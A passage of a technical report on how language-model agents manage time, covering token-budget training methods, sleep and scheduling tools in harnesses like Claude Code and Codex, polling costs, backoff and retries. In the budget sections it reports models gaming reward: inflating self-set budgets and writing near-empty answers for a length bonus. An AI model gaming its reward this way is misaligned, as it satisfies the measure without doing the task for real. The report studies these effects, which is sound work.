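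Research on small models suggests how such a setting could work. Muennighoff and colleagues tried two general prompts, one asking for short thinking and one for long, and found from only two runs that asking for longer thinking could increase both length and accuracy. Zhang, Huang and colleagues used a method called TLDR to train a model with several strengths of length penalty, which the user selects by asking for short, medium or long reasoning in the prompt. This training cut average response length by about half with little or no loss of accuracy. Commercial effort settings may rely on similar training. A model that responds well to "low" and "high" settings may still be unable to follow a request for 2,000 tokens of reasoning.

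### L1: training a model to follow a number

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model to do just that. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and 40,000 mathematics problems with known answers. To each problem they added a sentence such as "Think for 1,500 tokens", with a number drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. The model then learned through rewards for its answers, as in LARFT (an approach called reinforcement learning). They call the method length-controlled policy optimization, or LCPO, and its reward for the exact version is:

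> reward = C − α × |target length − actual length|

C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets how much length matters. With α at 0.0003, a correct answer that misses its target length by 500 tokens scores 0.85, while a wrong answer of exactly the right length scores 0. A correct answer would score below 0 only if it missed by more than 3,333 tokens, which was hardly possible in training because the model was limited to about 4,000 tokens. Training therefore gave the model little incentive to sacrifice correctness for length.

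The actual length in this formula covers the whole output, including the final answer, so the model can't meet its target by moving work from the reasoning into the answer, the workaround that undermined the 500-token cap. The penalty depends on the number of tokens by which the output misses its target, not the percentage. Missing by 100 tokens lowers the reward by 0.03 whether the target is 512 or 3,600 tokens, so short targets require less relative precision.

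The exact version, L1-Exact, trained for 700 steps. Aggarwal and Welleck then trained it for another 120 steps to respect an upper limit, which produced L1-Max. Its reward is:

> reward = C × clip(α × (limit − actual length) + 0.5, 0, 1)

"Clip" means that values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1. Wrong answers earn nothing at any length, and a correct answer exactly at the limit earns 0.5. If α is again 0.0003, finishing 1,000 tokens early raises the reward for a correct answer to 0.8, and running 1,000 over lowers it to 0.2. The slope gives some credit to correct answers that run slightly over and rewards stopping early when a problem is easy.

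Aggarwal and Welleck tested L1-Exact with targets of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens, and report an average error of about 3% on mathematics. This figure overstates the model's precision, because it is a signed average in which long and short responses cancel out. The root-mean-square error doesn't have this problem, because it squares each miss before averaging (and so gives large misses extra weight). They report both, along with results for a version called L1-Exact+ that had 500 more training steps:

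| Task | Model | Error of the average length | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | L1-Exact | 3.0% | 18.4% |
| Mathematics | L1-Exact+ | 3.2% | 10.0% |
| General reasoning | L1-Exact | 21.2% | 31.4% |
| General reasoning | L1-Exact+ | 10.9% | 16.8% |
| General knowledge | L1-Exact | 40.5% | 42.6% |
| General knowledge | L1-Exact+ | 23.6% | 33.5% |

Suppose an L1-Exact model writes 50 tokens per second and has a target of 3,600 tokens, which takes 72 seconds. An 18.4% error is then about 13 seconds, and the error after the extra training would be about 7 seconds. This precision is useful for planning but far too coarse for finishing at a particular second, even without queueing and other delays.

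Length control carried over only partly to other subjects. The general-reasoning tests were difficult science questions and law-school entrance questions, and the general-knowledge test was a broad multiple-choice exam. L1's length training included none of these tests. On general knowledge, L1-Exact's two error figures are almost the same, which suggests that its outputs were consistently too long or consistently too short. The largest misses came on general-knowledge questions with long targets. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that long reasoning isn't much use there, since a model has either learned such a fact or hasn't.

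On mathematics, words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in the model's 4,096-token outputs as in its 512-token ones, so it was doing more than padding its text to reach the longer target. Its accuracy also rose steadily with length. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, it was 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than a model from the same family under budget forcing, which often cuts off reasoning partway through. More precise length control came with slightly lower accuracy at long targets, where L1-Exact+ was less accurate than L1-Exact.

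### Why DeepSeek-R1 ignored its budget

L1 could follow a token target because its reward depended on that target. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model released in January 2025, had no such training. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested whether firm instructions could make up for the lack of it. They gave R1 the AIME 2024 problems with budgets from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. In the prompt, they told it to finish within 100 tokens of the budget, take the budget "very seriously" and keep track of it.

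R1 reasoned for about 8,000 tokens on average, whatever the budget. Raising the budget from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens lengthened its responses by about 20%, and going from there to 32,000 added only another 5%. Overall, a budget 32 times as large produced about a quarter more text. Two other wordings gave the same pattern. R1 mentioned the budget in its reasoning only once in all of the experiments. (Anyone who tested only the 8,000-token budget might have thought that R1 was following it.)

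Marjanović and colleagues then tried training a model to keep to a budget. They used a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, instead of R1, and an arithmetic game called CountDown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target value. The original reward covered only correctness and format. They compared four versions of the training:

| Version of the training | Result |
|---|---|
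| Original reward, no length term | No consistent adherence; highest accuracy |
| Original reward, with the budget stated in the prompt | No consistent adherence |
| One extra point for any response shorter than the budget | Very short, unhelpful responses |
| One extra point for landing within 100 tokens of the budget | Consistent adherence |

The version that rewarded short responses failed because it gave the extra point whether or not the answer was correct, so the model could earn it by writing almost nothing. L1-Max also rewards short responses, but it multiplies the length term by correctness, which removes that incentive. The version with the 100-token window worked because it penalized responses that were too short as well as those that were too long. The model needed time to learn the task first, so training began with a 600-token window and gradually narrowed it. The resulting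 model was more accurate with larger budgets, but it never matched the accuracy of the model trained with the original reward.

In one example, this model's output included a remark that it had stayed within its budget of about 300 tokens. Marjanović and colleagues interpret this as a sign that training made the model more aware of its token use. But models' estimates of their own output are unreliable, so it may have learned to write the remark without counting anything. The measured lengths are better evidence that the training worked.

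### Reminders of the remaining budget

*BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counts tokens as the model writes and inserts a special marker each time another eighth of the budget is used. The markers are similar to the running counts in dynamic length feedback, but they show the share of the budget remaining, and the model learns in training what they mean. Because they mark shares, the same eight markers work for a budget of any size. They also led to more accurate answers than markers placed every 50 or 250 tokens.

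Training began with 41,000 example solutions that already contained the markers. Reinforcement learning followed, with this reward:

> reward = 0.7 × correct + 0.15 × right format + 0.15 × max(1 − γ × ((budget − length) ÷ budget)², 0)

The reward strongly discourages exceeding the budget but only weakly encourages using all of it, because the factor γ is 16 for responses that exceed the budget and 1 for those within it. A response 10% under budget loses 1% of the length term, while one 10% over loses 16% and one 25% over loses all of it. A response that uses half the budget loses a quarter of the length term, or less than 0.04 of the total reward.

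The budgets shrank during training, from 6,000 tokens down to 2,000, followed by a final phase that mixed all sizes. The 1.5-billion-parameter model then completed this share of its responses to 500 mathematics problems within budget, without the software having to cut it off:

| Stage of training | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 6,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the 6,000-token stage | 47.0% | 67.8% | 76.2% | 85.6% |
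| After all stages | 79.8% | 95.4% | 95.0% | 97.2% |

These figures measure how well a model stays under a maximum, so they aren't comparable with L1's errors. The higher limits are easy to meet, since an untrained model of the same kind averages about 5,300 tokens on these problems. The 2,000-token limit is the real test, and one response in five exceeded it. Wen and colleagues also found that BudgetThinker used more of its budget than a competing method that tended to stop early. But an agent controlling its own latency couldn't count on such markers, because the provider would have to insert them.

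### Budgets that the model sets itself

Without any budget, a model's reasoning length mostly follows the difficulty of the problem. *SelfBudgeter* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small model trained on R1's output averaged 2,865 tokens on school mathematics, 5,327 on competition-style problems and 14,444 on AIME 2025. The model reasons longer where that is likely to help, but there is no evidence in these averages that it is aiming for a particular length. Marjanović and colleagues found that each problem has a best range of reasoning lengths, beyond which R1's accuracy falls. An agent that reasoned for longer just to fill time could therefore make its answer worse.

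SelfBudgeter makes the model's choice explicit. The model first writes a token budget and then a solution of about that length. Its reward has three parts: a penalty for the wrong format, a penalty for a budget larger than the original model needed to solve the problem, and a score for keeping to the budget. If the length misses the budget by more than a fraction α, the model gets the minimum score. Otherwise the score is:

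> score = s_min + (s_max − s_min) × ½ × [1 + cos(π × |length − best length| ÷ (2α × budget))]

A correct answer scores from 0.5 to 1, with the highest score at (1 − α) times the budget. A wrong answer scores from −0.5 to 0, with the highest score at (1 + α) times the budget. With α at 0.2 and a budget of 1,000 tokens, a correct answer scores highest at 800 tokens and lowest at 1,200. This is meant to encourage brevity when the model is right and more thought when it is wrong. It also means the model gains by finishing somewhat before its own stated budget.

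When α was fixed and large, the model exploited this by inflating its budget and then finishing near the bottom of the permitted range, so Li, Dong and colleagues lowered α gradually during training, from 6.0 to 0.1. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model shortened its responses by 61% on average across the three mathematics tests. Its accuracy stayed the same or improved, except on AIME, where it fell by about one percentage point. Among school-mathematics solutions that became much shorter and stayed correct, 96% of the reductions came from dropping filler such as "Hmm, okay", and 4% came from using a more efficient method.

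The version that kept to its budgets best (with α fixed at 0.2) came within 50% of them in 96% of responses and within 20% in 65%. A version that gave more accurate answers, having first learned from R1's long solutions, came within 50% only 71% to 78% of the time. Keeping to its own budget is easier for a model than following someone else's, because it can predict how much it would have written anyway. When Li, Dong and colleagues set the budget themselves, at values from 50 to 2,000 tokens, response length rose roughly linearly with the budget, but with only a moderate slope. Harder problems also got longer responses at the same budget, so a user who wanted a certain length would have to work out which budget to set for each kind of problem.

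They suggest that users could read the stated budget as an estimate of the waiting time, but this only works for users who know the decode speed. To weigh its reasoning against a deadline, a model would also need some representation of time, and ordinary training treats reasoning as if it took no time. *Engagement Process* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when reasoning does take time, using a framework that puts actions and observations on a shared timeline so that the world can change while an agent is still thinking.

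They first tested the idea on very simple learning agents, which are not language models. Each agent sees how hard and how urgent a task is and picks one of five modes of deliberation. The slower modes are more likely to succeed. One agent trained in a world where the clock runs during deliberation, and another in a world where it stops. Both then faced deadlines with the clock running:

| | Clock ran in training | Clock stopped in training |
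|---|---|---|
| Single task: used the slowest mode | 21.2% | 93.6% |
| Single task: missed the deadline | 0.0% | 79.0% |
| Single task: succeeded | 46.7% | 16.1% |
| Chain of tasks: missed the deadline | 3.7% | 88.9% |
| Chain of tasks: succeeded | 50.1% | 8.4% |

The agent trained without a time penalty almost always chose the slowest mode and ran out of time. In a chain of tasks, overthinking the early ones also left less time for the later ones. Li, Cao and colleagues report that a further training experiment taught a policy to adapt the text it generates to real-time constraints. The simple agents show why penalizing time during training matters, but their task was easier than a language model's would be, because they chose from five ready-made options and didn't have to judge how long their own text would take to write.

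### Frontier models in 2026

Apart from the Engagement Process work, these budget experiments date from 2025. The models that learned to follow budgets had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and R1 is now an old model. The results show that training can produce length control, but they provide little evidence of how much control current frontier models have.

The closest evidence on newer models is the token-target test by Zhang, Yang and colleagues described earlier, in which models from early 2026 missed their targets by 66% or more on average. L1-Exact's average miss on mathematics was at most 18%, because the average absolute error can't exceed the root-mean-square error. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and possibly the ways of counting tokens were different. Still, a tiny model trained on token targets was apparently much more precise than far larger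 models that probably weren't. Models also follow instructions about their reasoning less well than instructions about their output on the CoT-Control benchmark, which is a general reason for caution, although the benchmark tests the content of the reasoning and not its duration.

L1's reward isn't specific to small models. It requires only problems with checkable answers and a token count, which frontier developers already have. A frontier model that ignores token budgets today may do so only because it was never trained to follow them, and a fairly short round of training could teach it to.

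## Waiting through tools: sleep calls, scheduled wake-ups, polling and retries

A model can wait 30 seconds by putting that number in a tool call, and the computer's clock measures the wait. Filling the same 30 seconds by writing is harder because the model has to estimate its decode speed and hit a token target, and models are bad at both.

Small errors remain because writing the call and running the model call that follows both take time. If the two add 3 seconds, a 30-second wait takes 33 seconds and a ten-minute wait takes 603. This overhead stays about the same for longer waits, whereas errors in the length of a text usually grow with the text. Even if each wait is accurate, the timing of the whole run can be wrong, because the agent still has to judge how long its work will take. *AgentTime* (2026) tests this judgment directly.

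### Sleep commands and sleep tools

The simplest way to wait is the shell command `sleep`, which any agent with a terminal can run. `sleep 45` does nothing for 45 seconds and then exits. Many harnesses limit how long a command can keep the agent waiting. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, the limit is two minutes by default, and the model can raise it to as much as ten when it calls the command. Most commands that reach the limit move to the background and keep running, but Claude Code stops any command that starts with `sleep`. A model that runs `sleep 300` without raising the limit therefore waits two minutes instead of five.

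The model can also choose to start a command in the background and carry on with other work. Claude Code calls the model again when the command exits, so a background `sleep` command could serve as a timer. Unattended sessions limit background commands to at most two hours by default, while local interactive sessions don't limit them.

Codex handles the same command differently. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu et al., 2026) reprints the tool descriptions that the two harnesses gave their models in October 2026. Codex's command tool waits 10 seconds by default and 30 at most. If the command is still running, the tool returns a session number, and the model can check on the command with a second tool that waits between 5 seconds and 5 minutes per check. So a two-minute sleep in Codex takes at least two tool calls.

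Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RECEIPT*, compared how eight harnesses treat a shell command on Linux that runs for too long:

| Harness | What happens at the default limit |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | The command moves to the background after 120 s |
| Codex | The tool returns after 10 s |
| Gemini CLI | The harness ends the command after 300 s of inactivity |
| OpenCode | The harness ends the command after 120 s |
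| mini-SWE-agent | The harness ends the command after 30 s |
| Goose, Aider, Terminus 2 | No limit |

A 200-second sleep would run to the end in Gemini CLI but not in OpenCode or mini-SWE-agent. A model that doesn't know its harness's rules can therefore choose the right sleep duration and still not get the delay it intended.

Some agent toolkits include a sleep tool with a stated maximum duration. In Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit, the default maximum is 60 seconds, and the developer can change it. If the task is cancelled, the sleep ends immediately and the model receives a tool error. At the default maximum, a five-minute wait takes five calls. If each call adds 3 seconds of overhead, the wait lasts 315 seconds, unless the agent checks the time along the way and shortens the last sleep.

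### Wait actions in computer use

Computer-use tools let a model operate a desktop or browser by looking at screenshots and sending clicks and keystrokes. Programs and web pages take time to load, so these tools include an action that only waits. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the model chooses a duration of up to 300 seconds. Google's tool accepts a whole number of seconds and defaults to one. The wait action in Google's older Gemini 2.5 tool always lasted five seconds.

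OpenAI's wait action doesn't specify a duration, so the developer's code determines how long it lasts. The sample code in OpenAI's integration guide pauses for two seconds, and an OpenAI example for the Daytona sandbox (an isolated computer for agents) pauses for one. To pause for 30 seconds, an agent would need 15 waits in a row with the first and 30 with the second, and nothing in the action indicates which applies. The agent has more control if the developer lets it run its own scripts, an option OpenAI also describes, because a script can sleep for any length of time up to the developer's deadline.

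Even when the model chooses how long to wait, the developer's code can add to the delay. After every action, Google's sample code waits for the page to finish loading and then pauses for another second, so a 3-second wait lasts at least 4 seconds.

Waits can be more precise when the model sends several actions at once. With Anthropic's tool, one response can contain a click, a wait and a screenshot, which the developer's software runs in that order. The gap between the click and the screenshot depends only on the wait and the speed of the desktop. Queueing, reading and decode speed don't affect it because the model isn't involved between the two actions. The batch's start time still varies as usual.

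### Claude Code's scheduler

For longer waits, Claude Code can end its turn and have a prompt arrive later. Anthropic suggests using this to check on a deployment or a long build, or to set reminders. The user can name an interval, let the model choose one, or ask for a single reminder.

The model has the most control when the user starts a loop without naming an interval. After each pass through the task, it picks a delay between one minute and one hour based on what it has just seen. It might choose a short wait while a build is finishing and a longer one when nothing is pending. Claude Code prints the delay and the model's reason for it, which few other waits provide.

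The loop uses a tool called ScheduleWakeup. According to the description that Park and colleagues reprint, the model fills in a delay in seconds, a one-sentence explanation and a flag for whether anything has changed since the last pass. Claude Code raises delays below 60 seconds to 60 and lowers delays above 3,600 seconds to 3,600. A loop ends when the model asks for it to stop. If the model neither stops the loop nor schedules another pass, Claude Code wakes the model once more about 20 minutes later and ends the loop if the model again schedules nothing.

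When the user names an interval, Claude Code converts it into a cron expression, the Unix format for scheduling recurring jobs. Cron works in whole minutes, so Claude Code rounds seconds up to the next minute. It also rounds intervals that don't fit the format, such as 7 or 90 minutes, to the nearest one that does. A 7-minute interval doesn't fit because cron restarts its count every hour, so a run at 56 minutes past the hour would be followed by another only 4 minutes later.

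Claude Code's scheduler checks for due tasks every second, but it doesn't interrupt the model. If a task comes due while the model is busy, its prompt waits until the current turn ends, which could take a long time. If the same task comes due several times during that wait, Claude Code runs it only once. Scheduled tasks don't run while Claude Code is closed.

### Jitter in the schedule

Even an idle session may not start a task at the scheduled time, because Claude Code deliberately shifts many start times. People tend to schedule tasks for round times, and Anthropic explains that without these shifts, many sessions would call its service at the same moment.

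A recurring task starts late by up to half the gap to its next run, and by 30 minutes at most. A one-time task set for the hour or half hour starts up to 90 seconds early, and one set for any other minute isn't shifted:

| Scheduled time | When the task starts in an idle session |
|---|---|
| Every day at 9:00 | 0 to 30 minutes late |
| Every hour | 0 to 30 minutes late |
| At 7 and 37 minutes past each hour | 0 to 15 minutes late |
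| Every 10 minutes | 0 to 5 minutes late |
| Every 5 minutes | Not late; each run starts 15 seconds sooner |
| Once, at 9:00 | 0 to 90 seconds early |
| Once, at 9:03 | On time |

Every run of an evenly spaced task is delayed by the same amount. If a task set for 7 and 37 minutes past every hour has a delay of 14 minutes, it runs at 21 and 51 minutes past, so the runs are still 30 minutes apart. Recurring tasks are therefore good for keeping regular intervals but not for running at a particular time. For that, Anthropic recommends a one-time task set for an odd minute, such as 9:03.

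Tasks that run every five minutes are an exception because of prompt caching. By default, the stored copy of the conversation expires after five minutes. If a run started exactly five minutes after the last one, the copy would have just expired, and Anthropic's servers would have to process the whole conversation again. Starting each run 15 seconds sooner avoids this, which presumably means the runs are about 4 minutes 45 seconds apart.

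If Claude Code delays the start of an hourly task so that its report always arrives at 21 minutes past the hour, an observer might wrongly think the agent chose that minute.

### Polling

Agents often wait for an event rather than for a fixed time, such as for a build to finish, a price to reach a threshold or a colleague to reply. If an agent can't be notified automatically of the event, it has to poll, which means checking at intervals whether the event has happened.

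Suppose an agent checks for an event every *D* seconds, where *D* includes the time spent on the check itself. An agent that sleeps for 10 seconds and takes 5 seconds per check has a *D* of 15. If the event is equally likely to happen at any point between two checks, the agent notices it *D*/2 seconds late on average and *D* seconds late at worst. It then needs at least one model step to react.

| Gap between checks | Average delay | Longest delay | Checks per hour |
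|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 7.5 seconds | 15 seconds | 240 |
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 1 minute | 60 |
| 4.5 minutes | 2 minutes 15 seconds | 4.5 minutes | about 13 |
| 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 3 |

Halving the delay doubles the number of checks. An ordinary program can check a file thousands of times with almost no computation, but a language-model agent has to reread its whole conversation at every model call. Park and colleagues found that among runs with similar amounts of text, those with more tool calls cost 1.6 to 26 times as much.

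Caching makes the cost depend on the length of the wait. At the prices Park and colleagues list for Claude Opus 5.5, reading a 100,000-token conversation from the cache costs 2.2 cents. Once the cache has expired, reading and storing the conversation again costs 55 cents. Waiting 300 seconds instead of 270 can therefore make the next call slower and raise the cost of reading the conversation about 25-fold.

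The description of ScheduleWakeup includes this explanation, along with an instruction to avoid 300 seconds and wait either 270 seconds or at least 1,200. For an automated test run that takes about eight minutes, the recommended schedule is two waits of 270 seconds rather than eight of 60. An agent that follows this advice chooses its delays partly to suit the cache, so a 270-second wait is weak evidence of when the agent expects something to happen.

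The description also recommends waits of 20 to 30 minutes when there is nothing specific to watch. At the prices above, this isn't always the cheaper choice. Suppose each check takes three model calls: one to look up the status, one to schedule the next check and one to end the turn. With a 100,000-token conversation, checking every 270 seconds costs just under 90 cents an hour, and checking every 20 minutes costs about $1.78 because the cache has expired each time. Only waits of roughly 40 minutes or more work out cheaper than the frequent checks. (This leaves out the text that each check adds to the conversation, which favours longer waits.)

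How often to check also depends on how much a late reaction matters. If a check costs *c*, the expected wait is *T* and each minute of delay costs *w*, then the total cost is:

> total cost = *c* × *T*/*D* + *w* × *D*/2

The first term is the cost of all the checks, and the second is the average cost of noticing late. The total is lowest when *D* = √(2*cT*/*w*). If each check costs 7 cents, the expected wait is an hour and delay costs 50 cents a minute, the best gap is about 4 minutes. If the expected wait were four times as long, the best gap would double to about 8 minutes, but the cache would then expire between checks and each check would cost more.

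### Backoff

An agent can wait longer after each unsuccessful check instead of checking at fixed intervals. In exponential backoff, the wait usually doubles each time. If the first wait is one minute, the checks come 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63 minutes after the start. The agent needs very few checks, but it can notice the event very late, because each new wait is about as long as all the earlier ones combined. Capping the wait limits this delay.

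Suppose a build finishes after 40.5 minutes. Ignoring the time that the checks themselves take, four strategies compare as follows:

| Strategy | Checks needed | Build noticed after | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every minute | 41 | 41 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Every 10 minutes | 5 | 50 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| Doubling from 1 minute | 6 | 63 minutes | 22.5 minutes |
| Doubling from 1 minute, capped at 10 | 7 | 45 minutes | 4.5 minutes |

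Doubling the wait after each check works well when most events happen quickly and it matters little if the agent notices the rest late. It works badly for a build, which becomes more likely to finish as time goes on, so the checks should get closer together. An agent that expects a build to take 40 minutes could wait for most of that time and then check every minute or so.

This depends on a good estimate, and *Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (2026) argues that no estimate made before a tool starts can reliably predict how long it will take. Much better information is often available once the tool is running. In the paper's example, a compiler has reached file 40 of 66, which is enough to estimate roughly how much time remains. But the harness has turned off the progress counters, and the agent has sent the remaining output through a command that shows only the last lines. The paper is mainly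 about how servers should schedule their work, but an agent could use the same information to decide when to check again.

### Event notification

An agent doesn't need to poll if other software notifies it when the event happens. The agent then reacts one model step after the event, and the number of model calls doesn't depend on how long it waited. Claude Code already does this for background commands, and its tool description includes an instruction not to poll their output.

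In April, Anthropic (2026) added a tool called Monitor to replace shell loops that sleep and check. The model writes a small script that runs in the background, and each line the script prints reaches the model as a message. If a server can send its own updates, the model can subscribe to those instead. A watch ends after five minutes by default and 30 minutes at most, and the model has to restart it if it still needs it. The script may well poll, such as by checking a test run every few seconds, but those checks don't involve the model and cost almost nothing.

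*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) describes a harness for measurements and analyses that can take hours. The harness immediately replies that the work is still running, lets the agent do other things, and wakes it when the result arrives. The alternative is to give the agent separate tools for submitting a job and checking its status, which leaves the polling to the agent. *FAME* (2026) saves the agent's state to storage and shuts the agent down during the wait. The tool's reply then restarts it where it left off.

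Notifications can still reach the agent late if it is busy. In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark in which events happen while the agent works, notifications go into a queue that the agent sees at the start of its next step. If a step takes 30 seconds, an event during that step waits 15 seconds on average, as with polling. The developer decides which events trigger a notification, and the agent has to check for any others, such as messages from certain contacts.

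### How agents wait in practice

Most tool calls finish too quickly for polling to matter. *TraceLab* (2026), which analyses real sessions with coding agents, reports that 70% of Claude's tool calls took less than a second. Calls longer than a minute made up 4.9% of the total but 92% of the time spent on tools. For Codex, the figures were 3.1% and 61%. How an agent handles its few long waits therefore has a large effect on how long its work takes.

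Yang and colleagues studied how agents handle such waits in three months of work by six developers who used Claude Code and Codex. Of 52,953 shell commands, 81 ran into a time limit. Two people classified these independently and agreed that 27 were loops the agent had written to wait for a test run, a build or the output of another task. Such a loop polls efficiently because it runs inside a single tool call, but it fails if the event takes longer than the harness allows. The agents also issued 2,910 commands that only checked whether a process was still running. All the developers worked on the same product, so other teams' agents may behave differently.

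A controlled comparison comes from Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *SentinelBench*. They built imitations of ten websites on which scripted events happen over ten minutes, and gave agents 100 tasks such as watching a share price and reporting when it reached $500. Some agents had a plain sleep tool. Others had a tool called wait_for, which takes a condition in ordinary language and a maximum time. It compares the text of the page with earlier versions about once a second, and asks the language model whether the condition is true only when something new appears. Maldaner and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on a version of the tasks stretched to 40 minutes:

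| GPT-5.4 | Sleep, 10 minutes | wait_for, 10 minutes | Sleep, 40 minutes | wait_for, 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 68% | 75% | 56% | 69% |
| Median cost per task | $1.17 | $0.23 | $4.65 | $0.48 |
| Median reaction time | 42 s | 52 s | 39 s | 55 s |

The agents with the sleep tool mostly slept for only 5 to 10 seconds at a time, or didn't sleep at all. Such short sleeps are hard to justify, because a 10-second sleep adds about 5 seconds to the average delay, while GPT-5.4's median reaction time was around 40 seconds. Most of that time must have gone to model steps and finishing the task, since reaction time was measured until the agent had notified the user. Sleeping for 30 seconds instead of 10 would have increased the average reaction time by about 10 seconds and avoided many of the checks.

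Frequent checks also led GPT-5.4 to give up too early. In 20 of the tasks, the event never happened, and the right response was to keep watching until the end. GPT-5.4 did so in 19 of them with wait_for but only 14 with sleep. In some of the failures, it reported that it had found nothing and then stopped. In the 40-minute version, most failures with the sleep tool came from stopping before the event. An agent that polls has to decide after every check whether to keep waiting, so more checks give it more chances to stop. GPT-5.4 ran at its low reasoning setting, and Maldaner and colleagues didn't test the stronger models released since.

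Agents can also learn to change how they wait. In *BOXBOX* (2026), agents revise their own harness between tasks. One agent found that a command tool kept returning before builds and benchmarks had finished, so the model had to be called again just to keep waiting. The revised tool waits up to 180 seconds and checks for completion without calling the model.

Ideally, an agent would do useful work while it waits. *AsyncTool* (2026) tests this by giving agents several tasks at once and delaying the results of their tool calls. The delays made the agents clearly less successful. They had to track which results were still missing and which steps depended on them. The better agents switched tasks at suitable moments rather than as often as possible. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) attributes this kind of difficulty to training, in which models take turns with their environment and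 nothing happens while they think. It offers a framework that lets a model run several strands of work at once without further training, but describes agents as not yet reliable at setting up such strands themselves.

These benchmarks mostly compare models. *The Agent Board* (2026) proposes WaitBench, which keeps the model and tasks the same and varies the harness. It uses a simulated clock, so a day of waiting takes minutes, and measures the model calls, tokens and computing resources each harness uses while its agents wait. It also tests whether each wake-up arrives exactly once.

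### Retries

A retry repeats an action that an agent or its software has already tried. Client software handles some retries itself, such as when a provider's rate limit (a cap on requests or tokens per minute) blocks a request. The model hasn't received the blocked request, so it neither sets the delay nor detects it.

The model does have a choice when one of its own tools fails. If a website rejects a search because of too many requests, the harness passes the error to the model, which can try again at once, wait first, try something else or give up. The error message may state how long to wait, in which case the website largely determines the delay. If it doesn't, exponential backoff is a common approach. It makes more sense here than for a build because the longer waits give an overloaded server time to recover. Waits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds add up to 31 seconds over five retries.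 Software often adds a random amount to each wait so that clients that failed at the same time don't all retry at the same time, which is also why Claude Code shifts its schedules.

An agent can also repeat an action that succeeded, such as running a test suite again to see whether the result is stable, or rechecking a web page before reporting its contents. No error forces the repeat, so the extra time is the agent's choice. A forced retry can usually be identified in the log because it follows an error message.

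Retries add time in whole steps. If every attempt takes equally long, the total is:

> total time = attempts × time per attempt + (attempts − 1) × (waiting time + model step)

If a test suite runs for 90 seconds and the model step between runs takes 5 seconds, two attempts take 185 seconds and three take 280, with no other waiting. An agent that only repeated the tests could finish after 185 or 280 seconds but not after 230, whereas a sleep call would let it choose almost any duration. When the agent retries because of errors, it doesn't control the number of attempts either. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, the agent needs two on average, but one time in eight it needs more than three.

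A failed action can slow an agent down even when the action itself is quick. In Anthropic's computer-use tool, if one action in a batch fails, the developer's software skips the rest and reports the failure. The model then has to plan again, so one failed click adds at least one more model call, and the model may have to request the skipped actions again.

Some long waits are accidental. Many commands ask for a password or confirmation before they act. Yang and colleagues ran 125 such commands in a terminal where nobody typed an answer, and 123 hung. They also found 1,345 calls stuck waiting for input in public records of agents' work, including more than 300 from one program that asks for confirmation before a download. An agent may sit idle until a time limit and then try again, with the same result. Its log would show a long wait followed by a retry, although the agent had intended neither.

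## What models know about elapsed time and their own speed

To finish its work at a particular moment, an agent needs to know how long that work takes. It could forecast the runtime before starting, keep track of time while working, or estimate afterwards how long the work took. Being good at one of these doesn't imply being good at the others. For example, an agent that forecasts badly could still keep track of time if it can check a clock.

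Test results depend heavily on time cues, meaning anything in the agent's context that reveals the time or a duration, such as a timestamp or a tool's reported running time. An agent can seem to have a good sense of time when it is only reading its logs.

### The token-time hypothesis

Wang and colleagues propose that a language model can use text as a clock. According to their token-time hypothesis, models treat tokens as units of time and infer from the amount of text how much real time has passed:

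> wall-clock time = number of tokens × seconds per token

The seconds per token are the inverse of decode speed. Wang and colleagues apply the formula mainly to the model's own writing. It works poorly for the user's side of a conversation, because the length of a message is a poor guide to how long the user took to send it. A user may think for ten minutes and type one sentence, or paste in a long report within a second. The model doesn't run between its reply and the user's next message.

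Even for its own writing, a model can tell time from token counts only if its speed is constant and it knows that speed. In practice, speeds vary widely and the prompt doesn't normally include them. Token counts also leave out the time an agent spends waiting for tools.

Wang and colleagues first tested whether models connect a response's length with the time it took to generate. They showed six open models 300 pairs of chatbot responses with very different lengths and asked which response in each pair had taken longer. Some versions of the prompt contained only the text, and others added token counts or a log of start and finish times. In the hardest versions, the researchers altered the log so that the longer response had taken less time. They call these timestamps misleading, but the correct answer still matched the log because it recorded the durations directly.

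| Model | Text only | Token counts | Matching log | Conflicting log | Conflicting log and token counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.8% | 92.7% | 80.9% | 26.8% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 99.4% | 76.8% | 47.7% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.8% | 99.9% | 96.6% | 82.5% | 48.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91.3% | 99.9% | 93.5% | 74.0% | 40.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 87.9% | 100% | 99.2% | 98.0% | 94.3% |
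| QwQ-32B | 91.5% | 100% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.1% |

Guessing would score 50%, so every model did better than chance from the text alone. But in the versions without a log, the prompt stated that the same model had written both responses at the same constant speed, so the models only had to judge which text was longer. The results show that models know longer texts take longer to write, but not that they can tell how long a text takes.

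When the log and the length conflicted, the smaller models mostly relied on length. Qwen2.5-7B picked the longer response 87% of the time when it saw token counts alongside the log. The two reasoning models (last two rows) almost always relied on the log, probably because they worked out the durations step by step.

### Forecasts of short tasks

Garikaparthi asked models to estimate how many seconds they would take to complete each of 68 tasks, then timed them. The tasks ranged from writing a "hello world" program to implementing a regex engine (software that searches text for patterns), and most took the commercial models between 1 and 90 seconds.

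| Model | Median forecast ÷ actual time | Correlation with actual time |
|---|---|---|
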